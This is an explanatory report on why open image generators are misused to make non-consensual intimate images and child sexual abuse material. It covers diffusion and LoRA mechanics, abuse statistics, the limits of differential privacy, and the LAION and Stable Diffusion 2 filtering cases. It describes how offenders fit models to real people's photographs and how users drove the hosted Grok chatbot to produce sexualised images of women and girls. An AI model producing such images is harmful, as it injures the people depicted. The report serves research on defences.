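# Safeguards against harmful images from open image generators, and why privacy-preserving training is not enough

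## How do open image generators work, and how are they misused?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some generators are hosted services, which run on their operator's computers and let users send requests without having a copy of the model. Others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, is the best-known open family, and artists, researchers and hobbyists have built on it extensively. Some people also use open models to make realistic sexual images of classmates, former partners, celebrities and children.

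Developers, hosting sites and governments have responded with safeguards at almost every stage. They filter training data, alter weights, check finished images, add hidden marks, remove uploads and pass criminal laws. Many of these measures work well only while the operator controls the computer running the model. With an open-weight model, the user controls that computer, so how well a safeguard works depends a good deal on which part of the system it is in.

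### From prompt to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), a paper on getting better pictures from short prompts, describes the usual three parts. A text encoder, itself a pretrained language model, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A denoising network uses those vectors to turn a block of noise into a compressed version of an image, called the latent. A decoder expands the latent into pixels. The image is compressed because denoising a latent takes far less computation than denoising every pixel.

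Training starts from a picture with a caption. The software compresses the picture into a latent $z_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $t$ measures how far the noise has got. At $t=0$ the latent is clean, and at $t=1$ only noise remains. The network receives the noisy latent, the value of $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average squared error small over a very large collection of images:

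$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

A network that can predict the noise in a picture can also make pictures. The program gives the network pure noise and a prompt, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats until an image is left.

Newer models mostly use a variant called flow matching, which sets $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$ and trains the network to predict the "velocity" $v = \epsilon - z_0$. The predicted velocity also gives a prediction of the noise, since $z_t + (1-t)v = \epsilon$. Using flow matching doesn't change how the models can be misused.

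Left to itself, the network follows a prompt rather loosely. Guidance makes it follow more closely. At each step the program asks for two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty caption ($\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

With $w=1$, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger $w$ makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety somewhat.

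The training objective has no term for who is in a picture or whether they agreed to be in it. The network learns whatever links between captions and images reduce its error, and it can combine things it learned separately.

### Photographs, fine-tuning and LoRA

Editing a photograph uses the same components. In *Paint-Anything* (2026), a system for controlling colour in images, the encoder compresses the uploaded photograph into its own latent, and the denoising network receives that clean latent alongside the noisy one. Training is otherwise unchanged. *FlowID* (2026), a system for forensic identification, describes another method, in which the software runs the denoising process backwards from the photograph to a partly noisy state, then forwards again under a new prompt. A third technique, inpainting, regenerates one region of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. In all three, the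 uploaded photograph supplies the person's likeness, so that person need not appear in the model's training data.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, with the same objective as before. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which may mean billions of numbers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is much cheaper. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

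$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the correction holds about 131,000, less than one percent as many. The result is a small add-on file that gives the model a new subject, style or ability, and that people can share separately from the model. Most uses are harmless. For example, *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* trains only a LoRA on the text encoder. But Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) note in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that offenders use the same methods to fit models to particular children or to explicit content.

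### Three users

It helps to keep three people apart, because most safeguards stop one of them and miss another.

A person using a hosted image generator types a prompt on a website, perhaps uploads a photograph, and receives whatever the operator allows. The operator can keep logs, refuse requests, close the person's account and quickly replace the model.

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer without changing its weights, whatever the developer trained into those weights or kept out of them still applies. A separate program that runs alongside the model, such as the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, applies only as long as the user keeps it. No operator sees the requests, and releasing a safer version later does not change the copy already downloaded.

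The retrainer also changes the weights, by fine-tuning the model or adding a LoRA. Someone who downloads a variant that a stranger has already retrained can do much the same things without knowing how to retrain a model. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that after the download, nobody can limit what either of them does with the model.

### What counts as NCII and CSAM

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term broadly to cover making the images, distributing them, and threatening to do either to extort money. The paper avoids the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" wrongly implies consent.

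Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexually explicit imagery of children, including imagery made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) defines AI-made CSAM as images or video of child sexual abuse created entirely by generative AI or with its help. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed. An AI-made sexual image of an identifiable child is both NCII and CSAM.

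A generated picture can hurt a real person if her face is recognisable. The harm comes from other people recognising her, and it makes no difference to them or to her that a network invented the body. Ding and colleagues list psychological, financial and reputational damage, and describe victims who withdraw from online life for fear of more harassment. Offenders can also use a picture to threaten someone before anyone else sees it. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), in *Generative AI (GAI)*, describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude image, so the offender generated one and used it for blackmail.

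Pictures that resemble no real person are a harder case, and the arguments against them differ in strength. Some come from models that offenders fine-tuned on photographs of real abuse, so survivors' images were used to make them. Investigators also lose time working out whether a realistic image shows a child who needs rescue, and the IWF reports that offenders claim genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add a risk that such material normalises abuse and draws people into offending. The case against synthetic CSAM does not depend on this last argument, which rests more on theories of offending than on direct measurement.

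### The releases of 2022 and the supply chain

People faked intimate images long before 2022, first with photo editors and later with face-swapping programs. This took skill or gave unconvincing results, and often both. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the change in 2022 to two releases four months apart.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service. By its own account, the company had filtered explicit images out of the training data and hired outsiders to probe the model. It also blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the outputs, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make intimate images of particular people at scale.

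Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 with open weights in August 2022. Its developers had trained it on LAION-5B, a loosely filtered collection of images from the web, and it came with a licence, a user agreement and a safety checker. None of these measures seriously hindered misuse. Early abuse mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces the model could already generate. Within months, hobbyists had built software that could train the model to generate a new face from a handful of photographs, which made it possible to target private individuals using ordinary pictures such as school portraits.

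The comparison is suggestive, but the two models differed in their training data, filters and openness, so it does not show how much of the damage was due to open weights alone. Hosting a model gives its operator the power to stop misuse, but does not guarantee that the operator will use it. Ding and colleagues recount that in December 2025, users of the social network X got its hosted chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

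Since 2022, a supply chain has developed around open models. A developer trains a model and publishes the weights. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores and distributes them. A modifier downloads the model, fine-tunes it and uploads the new variant, which others modify in turn. An app builder puts a variant behind a simple website or phone app, and a user pays to upload a photograph. Apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image are called nudifiers. Their customers count as hosted users because they never handle a model themselves, but the operator is selling the images that safeguards are supposed to prevent, and usually uses a retrainer's model to make them.

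Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosting platforms the bottlenecks in this chain because there are few of them and very many users. The platforms are still large, and Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRA add-ons of every kind through its site in 2024. Ding and colleagues map a wider chain of eleven kinds of technology. It includes search engines, advertising networks, app stores and payment processors, because a nudifier also needs customers and income. The wider chain gives regulators more places to intervene. It also helps explain why removing a single app achieves so little while everything it was built from remains available.

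### How much of it is there?

The most quoted and most misread numbers come from NCMEC, whose CyberTipline collects reports of suspected child exploitation from technology companies and the public. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, an increase that is easily mistaken for an equally steep rise in generated images.

Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, these related to potential CSAM detected in AI training data. They concern images that might have been used to train a model, so they are not evidence of what models generated.

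NCMEC's count of AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 has been misread as a count of reports of AI-generated material. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave 440,419 AI-related reports for that period, against 6,835 a year earlier. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeat the larger number as reports "of AI-generated material" and compare it with 7,000 for 2023 and 2024 together, although NCMEC's own totals for those two years come to more than 71,000. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) traces the error to the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box that companies ticked for very different reasons. The New York Times had counted 485,000 AI-related reports from companies for that half-year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. According to Amazon, none of those 380,000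 concerned AI-generated material. Its software had compared training images with a database of known CSAM, on a deliberately loose setting, so many of the matches were false alarms.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) now gives a breakdown for the whole of 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services (training data) | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, other companies | over 12,000 |
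| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based abuse | 3,000 |
| AI involved, role unclear | over 133,000 |

The three rows about users who made, held or tried to make abusive images total 182,000, around 12 percent of the headline figure. The narrowest row, 7,000, is less than half of one percent. Without Amazon, the rows total about 330,000, some 70,000 less than the rounded totals imply. The missing reports may belong in the last row, because EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports with an unclear role at more than 200,000.

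The number of reports also differs from the number of images, so counts of labelled files are a better measure of generated material. Staff at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted the files had flagged only about 11,000 as AI-generated. For comparison, companies submitted 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

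The IWF counts differently, since its analysts look at each file. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 8,029 criminal AI images and videos in 2025 and 15,036 over 2024 and 2025. The growth rate depends on what is counted. In 2025, files rose by about 14 percent, reports by 154 percent, and videos from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting videos from the totals shows that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. The IWF's analysts think that makers moved to video once good open video models appeared. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed...* (2026). That is about 40 percent more still images than in all of 2025, but fewer than in all of 2024.

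The IWF's totals are minimum counts, because they depend on where its analysts search and whether they can tell that an image is AI-generated. Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) explains that analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says so, or if its maker left information about how AI was used. Better generators make fewer mistakes, so more of their output will pass for photographs.

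Surveys and victims' reports reveal some of the cases that hotlines miss. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. In Britain, children filed 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The evidence for adults is thinner and mostly indirect. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research firm Graphika, which counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023.

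None of the hotline figures distinguish between people who use a hosted generator, those who download one, and those who retrain one. Companies filed more than 99 percent of the CyberTipline reports NCMEC received in 2025, but they have nothing to report when someone generates images offline at home. Those images enter the statistics only if they later turn up somewhere else.

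## Why does privacy-preserving training not stop fake images of real people?

Image generators learn from photographs of people, most of whom never agreed to it. Differential privacy, a well-developed response to this problem, gives everyone pictured in the training data a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the model reveals about its training images. This guarantee doesn't prevent the generator from being used to make fake sexual images of those people, because someone making a fake usually supplies the victim's picture.

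### Memorization

A diffusion model can sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorization. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In verbatim memorization, a user enters the original caption and gets a near-identical copy of the image. In template memorization, the output stays close to the training image but differs in details that don't change its meaning.

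Diffusion models are unusually prone to reproducing their training images. *DP-LDMs* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack by Nicholas Carlini and others that extracted more than twice as much training data from diffusion models as from GANs, an older kind of generator. The copied image could be a medical scan, a private document or a recognisable face. If someone's real intimate photograph were in the training data, a stranger might be able to extract it.

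Lebensold, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024) tested a worst case in *DP-RDM*, using a generator that looks up reference pictures before it draws. They gave it a collection of blank images plus one illustration of the Eiffel Tower with a stock agency's watermark. The watermark was still visible in the generated pictures when the generator used six references at once.

Some methods reduce copying of training images but lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, noticed that a model's error is abnormally low on the images it memorizes. Their method skips such images during training, and also trains several models on separate parts of the data and averages them. It cut the number of memorized images by 75 to 91 percent on three small datasets, and lowered a memorization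 score by 46.7 percent when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. Zhao and colleagues' method steers denoising away from the memorized image during generation, without changing the model's weights. Like differential privacy, both methods address copies of training images.

### The guarantee

Take a training set $D$ and a neighbouring set $D'$ that differs from it by one image. Training involves chance, so each set could lead to many different models. Let $M(D)$ be the model that comes out of training on $D$, and let $S$ be any collection of possible models, for example all those that reproduce one particular photograph. The training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring sets and every $S$,

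$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ controls how far apart the two probabilities may be, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000 or one in a million. At $\varepsilon=0$ the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is 1, so the image can change the probability by at most $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=1$ one probability can be about 2.7 times the other, and at $\varepsilon=10$, a common setting in research on images, about 22,000 times. Either set can be $D$, so the limit applies in both directions.

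The guarantee also holds no matter what people do with the model later, as long as they don't use the private images again. This property is called post-processing.

### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. In ordinary training, the software draws a batch of images and computes a gradient $g_i$ for each one, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on that image. It then averages the gradients and takes a small step. DP-SGD first limits the length of each gradient to a fixed value $C$ and then adds random noise to the sum:

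$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)},\qquad \tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If $C=1$, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.3 is unchanged. Adding or removing one image can therefore change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each training step adds a little privacy loss, so the developer chooses $\sigma$ to keep the total over the whole run within the budget.

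The noise in DP-SGD hides a detail that occurs in a single photograph, but the model still learns patterns that thousands of photographs share, because their gradients point in similar directions and add up. DP-SGD is meant to work this way, since a model that learned nothing from its data would be useless, even though it would be private.

### What private generators can do, and what it costs

The noise is added to every trainable weight. For $p$ trainable weights, its total length is roughly $\sigma C\sqrt{p}$, while the useful signal from a batch has a length of at most $BC$. Training fewer weights therefore reduces the total noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about a billion weights, so $\sqrt p$ is about 32,000 if all of them are trained. In *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Tsai, Li and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train only 470,000 weights, which reduces $\sqrt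 p$ to about 690. Large batches also help because they strengthen the signal.

Researchers mostly measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score is better, and scores from different datasets or experimental set-ups aren't comparable. When Liu and colleagues raised the batch size from 512 to 8,192 images, their FID on small pictures of faces improved from 17.2 to 14.3 at $\varepsilon=10$. They were also the first to generate 256-by-256-pixel faces from text prompts under the guarantee, with an FID of 15.6.

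Private training can also fail to produce usable images. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Training a private LoRA on all the attention layers, the usual choice, gave an FID of 384.3. A classifier trained on the resulting images was right only 13.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Leaving the middle part of the network out of the training brought the FID down to 31.3. Their method, which trains only the weight matrices with the largest gradients, reached 24.6, compared with 12.9 without privacy.

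| FID (lower is better) | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 12.9 | 24.6 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, faces generated by gender | – | 19.0 | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| Tsai and colleagues, faces generated by gender | – | 17.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| Tsai and colleagues, faces from a learned prompt word | 41.1 | 48.9 | 64.9 | 72.6 |

All the results in the table come from models first trained on public images without privacy protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, describes private training from scratch as very expensive and often less useful. The diffusion models in *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), which uses no public data, have only 3.8 million parameters. Lebensold and colleagues avoided private training by having a public model look up private pictures and blend them with noise. At $\varepsilon=10$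 they generated up to 10,000 images with an FID of 10.9, compared with 14.4 using only public pictures. In 2024, they considered private training on internet-scale collections infeasible.

Relying on public data leaves a large gap in the protection. Liu and colleagues built their text-to-image model from one already trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. The privacy guarantee covers the private faces they added afterwards, but not anyone whose photograph was already in LAION. The researchers acknowledge that public data may be sensitive and hope for better-curated collections.

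### Why fakes remain possible

Suppose a developer solved all of this and trained an entire generator privately. The case that it could still produce fake intimate images rests on three premises:

1. Differential privacy compares training with one example to training without it.
2. A harmful ability that a model learned from many examples survives the removal of any one of them.
3. The victim's likeness can arrive after training, in an uploaded photograph or a LoRA.

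If these premises are true, a model can satisfy the guarantee and still make a sexual image of a real person. The first premise is just the definition. The claim about removing one example is common sense, and for a private model it also follows from the inequality. Let $S$ be the set of models that cannot make sexual images, and suppose that training on the full dataset produces such a model one time in a hundred. With $\varepsilon=1$, and ignoring the tiny $\delta$, training without any one image does so at most 2.7 times in a hundred, so the ability survives at least 97 percent of the time. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it even less likely that one image matters.

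Lebensold and colleagues found in simulations that a generator can draw on common concepts with little loss of privacy. They tested their look-up method on a concept that appears in one of every thousand pictures in a collection of 100 million. Generating 1,000 images of it used a privacy budget of only 0.21. The calculation does not depend on whether the concept is harmless.

The harmful combination doesn't need to be in the training data. Kale and colleagues tested this with celebrity portraits, using harmless features as stand-ins. They trained generators on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without eyeglasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with eyeglasses who were not blonde. No picture showed both features, yet the models generated blonde people wearing eyeglasses, in about 0.1 percent of outputs with 750 eyeglasses pictures and 1.5 percent with 1,000. In a version with black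 hair, the researchers steered the model towards both features and got the combination 9 percent of the time with 64 eyeglasses pictures and 27 percent with 250.

These were small models, and hair colour and eyeglasses may be easier to combine than the concepts that matter for abuse. The researchers also used ordinary training, so they didn't measure the effect of privacy noise. Still, the training data contained no picture of a blonde person in eyeglasses to remove or protect. The models produced the combination after learning from thousands of individually unremarkable pictures. Removing a whole category of images before training is a different measure because it removes all those examples together.

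Image editing takes the victim's likeness from an uploaded photograph, and a LoRA can teach a model a new face. Someone who makes a LoRA from a classmate's photographs has no reason to train it privately. Because he doesn't use the original dataset, the post-processing property means the developer's privacy guarantee still holds for the people in that dataset, but it doesn't protect the classmate from the LoRA.

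After a reviewer raised the risk of harmful images of people, Liu and colleagues added a statement that their method for building private generators "does not stop malicious users from creating harmful content", because the model will respond to any prompt. Tsai and colleagues mention that some images from their experiment with a learned prompt word were not safe for work, although they were trying to generate celebrity portraits. They had privately fitted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a set of faces, which did not remove what the model had already learned.

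### Three cases

**A photograph in the training data.** Suppose the dataset contains one copy of a woman's holiday photograph. Without it, the chance that training produces a model that reproduces the picture might be one in a billion. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, including the photograph can raise that chance to about one in a million at most, and nearly all of that is $\delta$. Differential privacy solves this problem of reproduction, which would matter a great deal if the photograph were intimate. The protection weakens if the dataset holds many copies, because removing one leaves the rest, so it helps to delete duplicates before training.

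At best, differential privacy makes a person about as safe as if their photographs had never been in the training data. A student whose pictures were never in the training set already has that protection, but someone can still upload her school portrait to a nudifier, or train a LoRA on pictures from her social media account, and get a fake nude.

**A public figure with 20 photographs.** The guarantee covers one image at a time, so protecting all 20 means applying the inequality 20 times, removing one photograph at each step. Let $D_{20}$ be the dataset without any of them. Leaving out $\delta$ again,

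$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{20\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{20})\in S]$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ per image, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. If a model trained without her photographs had a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to draw her face from her name alone, the guarantee would allow that chance to rise to almost one in two. Including $\delta$, the allowance for failure, weakens the guarantee further. It grows from one in a million per image to about 282 for all her photographs, and a limit on a probability is meaningless once it exceeds 1.

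The factor of 485 million is an upper limit, and the factor for a real model might be far lower. With enough noise, the model might learn very little about her face from 20 pictures among millions, but the developer could no longer guarantee that. Liu and colleagues claim too much when they write that faces from the private dataset will not appear in generated images, because a per-image guarantee gives much less protection to someone who appears in several images. Celebrities, who were the main early targets of abuse with Stable Diffusion, often have thousands of photographs online.

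### Could the guarantee cover a whole person?

Developers could protect all of a person's images together rather than one at a time. They would call two datasets neighbours when they differ by *all* the images of one person, and limit the combined influence of those images during training. Then $\varepsilon=1$ would cover the public figure's 20 photographs together, which would improve her protection by reducing the factor from 485 million to 2.7.

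Protecting each person, rather than each image, would also be hard. The developer would have to work out who is in each picture, which for a web-scale collection probably means running face recognition on millions of strangers. Group photographs would belong to several people. Training would also need more noise. Reaching the same total simply by protecting each image more strongly would require $\varepsilon=0.05$ per image, far below the values in the table. Liu and colleagues add that it is unclear whether pictures that merely look similar to a private one get the same protection, and that researchers don't agree on what privacy should mean for generated images.

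Even a perfect version would not protect the student, because the dataset had no images of her to group together. Anyone could still make fake images of the public figure by uploading her photograph or training a LoRA on it. And the model could still make sexual images if it had learned to do so from images of thousands of different people, since removing all the images of any one person would change the model very little.

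### Would the noise at least make fakes less convincing?

Private training limits gradients and adds noise, which often damages fine texture, particularly in images with fine structure such as human faces (Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues, *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, 2026). A tiny generator trained privately from scratch would therefore be a poor tool for making fakes, and for most other purposes.

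The private generators that produce good pictures get much of their realism from public pretraining, which adds no privacy noise. Bayrooti and colleagues go further by privately training a model only on the coarse structure of each image, such as shapes and facial features, and using a publicly trained model to fill in details such as skin texture. Adding the details causes no further privacy loss because it is post-processing of the private model's output. This helps hospitals that want to share realistic synthetic scans, but it also removes much of the noise's effect on the quality of fakes.

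The loss of quality can also be modest. When Tsai and colleagues cut the privacy budget from $\varepsilon=10$ to $\varepsilon=1$, the FID of their generated faces rose only from 17.2 to 20.0. Someone retraining an open-weight model can continue training without noise to recover some of the lost quality, or use an ordinary model already in circulation. A fake doesn't have to be flawless to hurt someone, as long as people recognise her. Researchers are also trying to make private generators as good as ordinary ones, so any accidental protection the noise gives today will shrink as they succeed.

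## Can filtering the training data keep a model from making harmful images?

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one picture, while data filtering limits what it learns about a whole category. Before training, the developer removes every picture of a chosen kind that its software can find, so the model has little or nothing of that kind to learn from. Filtering shapes the weights themselves, so a user who downloads them and wants such images has to find prompts that still produce them or retrain the model on the kind of pictures the developer removed.

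### How developers filter

As Kale and colleagues note, developers can refuse to collect anything from websites known to host CSAM. This is the crudest step, and they can follow it by comparing the files they did collect with lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Child-protection organisations keep these lists for abuse images their analysts have confirmed, so a developer can check billions of files without anyone looking at them. An exact hash, such as MD5, changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Neither kind can find an abuse image that no analyst has seen before.

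To filter new images, developers need a classifier, a program that scores each picture for how likely it is to be sexual. They pick a threshold and remove every picture that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more sexual images but also removes more innocent ones. Classifiers for CSAM itself are hard to build because the law bars most developers from holding examples. Kale and colleagues explain that developers can get the hashes but, with narrow exceptions, cannot look at the material or train on it. In the United States, generating CSAM is a crime, so developers can't test the finished model by asking it for CSAM. They test with harmless substitutes or don't test at all.

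Removing CSAM is also not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. To prevent that, a developer has to remove either adult sexual content or children from the training data. Only removing sexual content also makes it harder to create fake nudes of adults, such as a former partner. But Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that "child" is much easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". The child-safety group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

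A developer could also remove all images of people from the training data. OpenAI tried this with GLIDE, an early model, and afterwards could not get it to produce images of people, whether harmful or harmless. This solves the problem, but hardly anyone would want a generator that can't depict people.

### What the filters missed in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1, shows how hard even the first steps of filtering are. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled it from a public crawl of the web and ran its own filters for illegal content before releasing it. The dataset's more than five billion entries are links with captions, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them separately.

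Those filters let some abuse images through. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, checked the dataset and confirmed 1,008 working links to CSAM or likely CSAM. The researchers relied mainly on hashing tools such as PhotoDNA, never viewed the abuse images, and reported the matches to NCMEC (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed the matches where it could. Some of the pictures came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so a list of banned websites would not have kept them all out.

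LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. LAION (2024) compared the dataset's entries with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P, plus 3,114 from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM in the original dataset, because many of those links probably no longer work.

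This is too confident, since hash lists cover only images that somebody has already found. LAION's matching was also exact, so it would have missed a resized copy of a known image. The IWF and C3P lists, with 16 million hashes between them, matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links that LAION removed. At least 1,089 links, nearly half, turned up only because Thiel had supplied extra hashes. LAION does concede that current filters alone cannot guarantee that a web-scale dataset is free of CSAM.

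Those images were about 0.00004 percent of the dataset. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought that they probably affected what Stable Diffusion could make, and that training on them compounded the abuse of victims who appear many times. The concern about particular victims is serious, because models are more likely to memorize repeated images. But the model had far more material for learning to draw sexual images in general. When LAION made a stricter version of the cleaned dataset, without most of the sexual content, it removed 176 million entries, or 3 percent. Two thousand links can't have added much to that general ability, although nobody can lawfully run the experiment that would settle it.

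LAION's other new version uses a looser filter. It drops an entry only if the classifier is at least 95 percent sure and the caption also contains suspicious words, which removes 65 million entries. A developer who trains on this version without further filtering avoids the known CSAM, but the data still includes most of the adult content, as well as ordinary pictures of children, and a model can combine the two to generate new CSAM.

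Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel's report recommended that developers withdraw those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had partnered with Stability AI, took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face around the time the cleaned dataset appeared. The model had been public for almost two years by then.

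### Did the filter in Stable Diffusion 2 work?

Stability AI had tried a much broader filter by then. It trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on part of LAION-5B after removing adult content with LAION's classifier. Kamachee and colleagues regard this as the best real-world evidence that filtering works. They searched Civitai for sexual images and for sexual model variants made with each version. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

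| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Version 1 compared with version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual images | over 179,345 | 128 | over 1,401 times |
| Sexual model variants | 37,075 | 186 | 199 times |
| Sexual variants per ordinary variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 times |
| Ordinary variants (implied) | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 81 times |

The first row is the hardest to interpret because people may simply have disliked version 2. One Reddit user whom Kamachee and colleagues quote called it poor for celebrities and artists as well as for sexual content. General unpopularity would make all variants scarcer, and ordinary variants are about 81 times scarcer too. Dividing the 199-fold drop in sexual variants by 81 leaves a factor of about 2.5 that general unpopularity does not explain. Civitai held 186 sexual variants of version 2, but it would have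 held about 455 if the ratio of sexual to ordinary variants had been the same as for version 1.

So the filter's effect looks much smaller than the headline figure, but 2.5 may well be too low. Another user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 precisely because it couldn't generate sexual content. If the filter drove some users away, part of the factor of 81 is due to the filter, and dividing by 81 removes some of the filter's effect. The true effect on variants probably lies between 2.5 and 199, but these counts aren't enough to narrow that range. The same check isn't possible for the images, because the comparison has no count of ordinary images.

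A second difficulty is that the people who gave up on version 2 still had version 1, which was free and already on their computers. Civitai's numbers are good evidence that these people preferred the unfiltered model, but much weaker evidence that anyone made fewer sexual images overall. The numbers also don't separate images of real people from the rest.

### Measuring difficulty as a game

Creţu and colleagues asked how much work a determined person would need to do to get harmful images from a filtered model.

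The researchers define security through a game, as cryptographers do. An attacker who has the weights may first alter the model. Any attacker then chooses a prompt and some starting noise, generates an image, and wins if it has the properties the attacker wanted. Ideally, no attacker could ever win. But nobody can try every prompt and every way of retraining a model, so the researchers instead measure how long a particular attacker would need to win.

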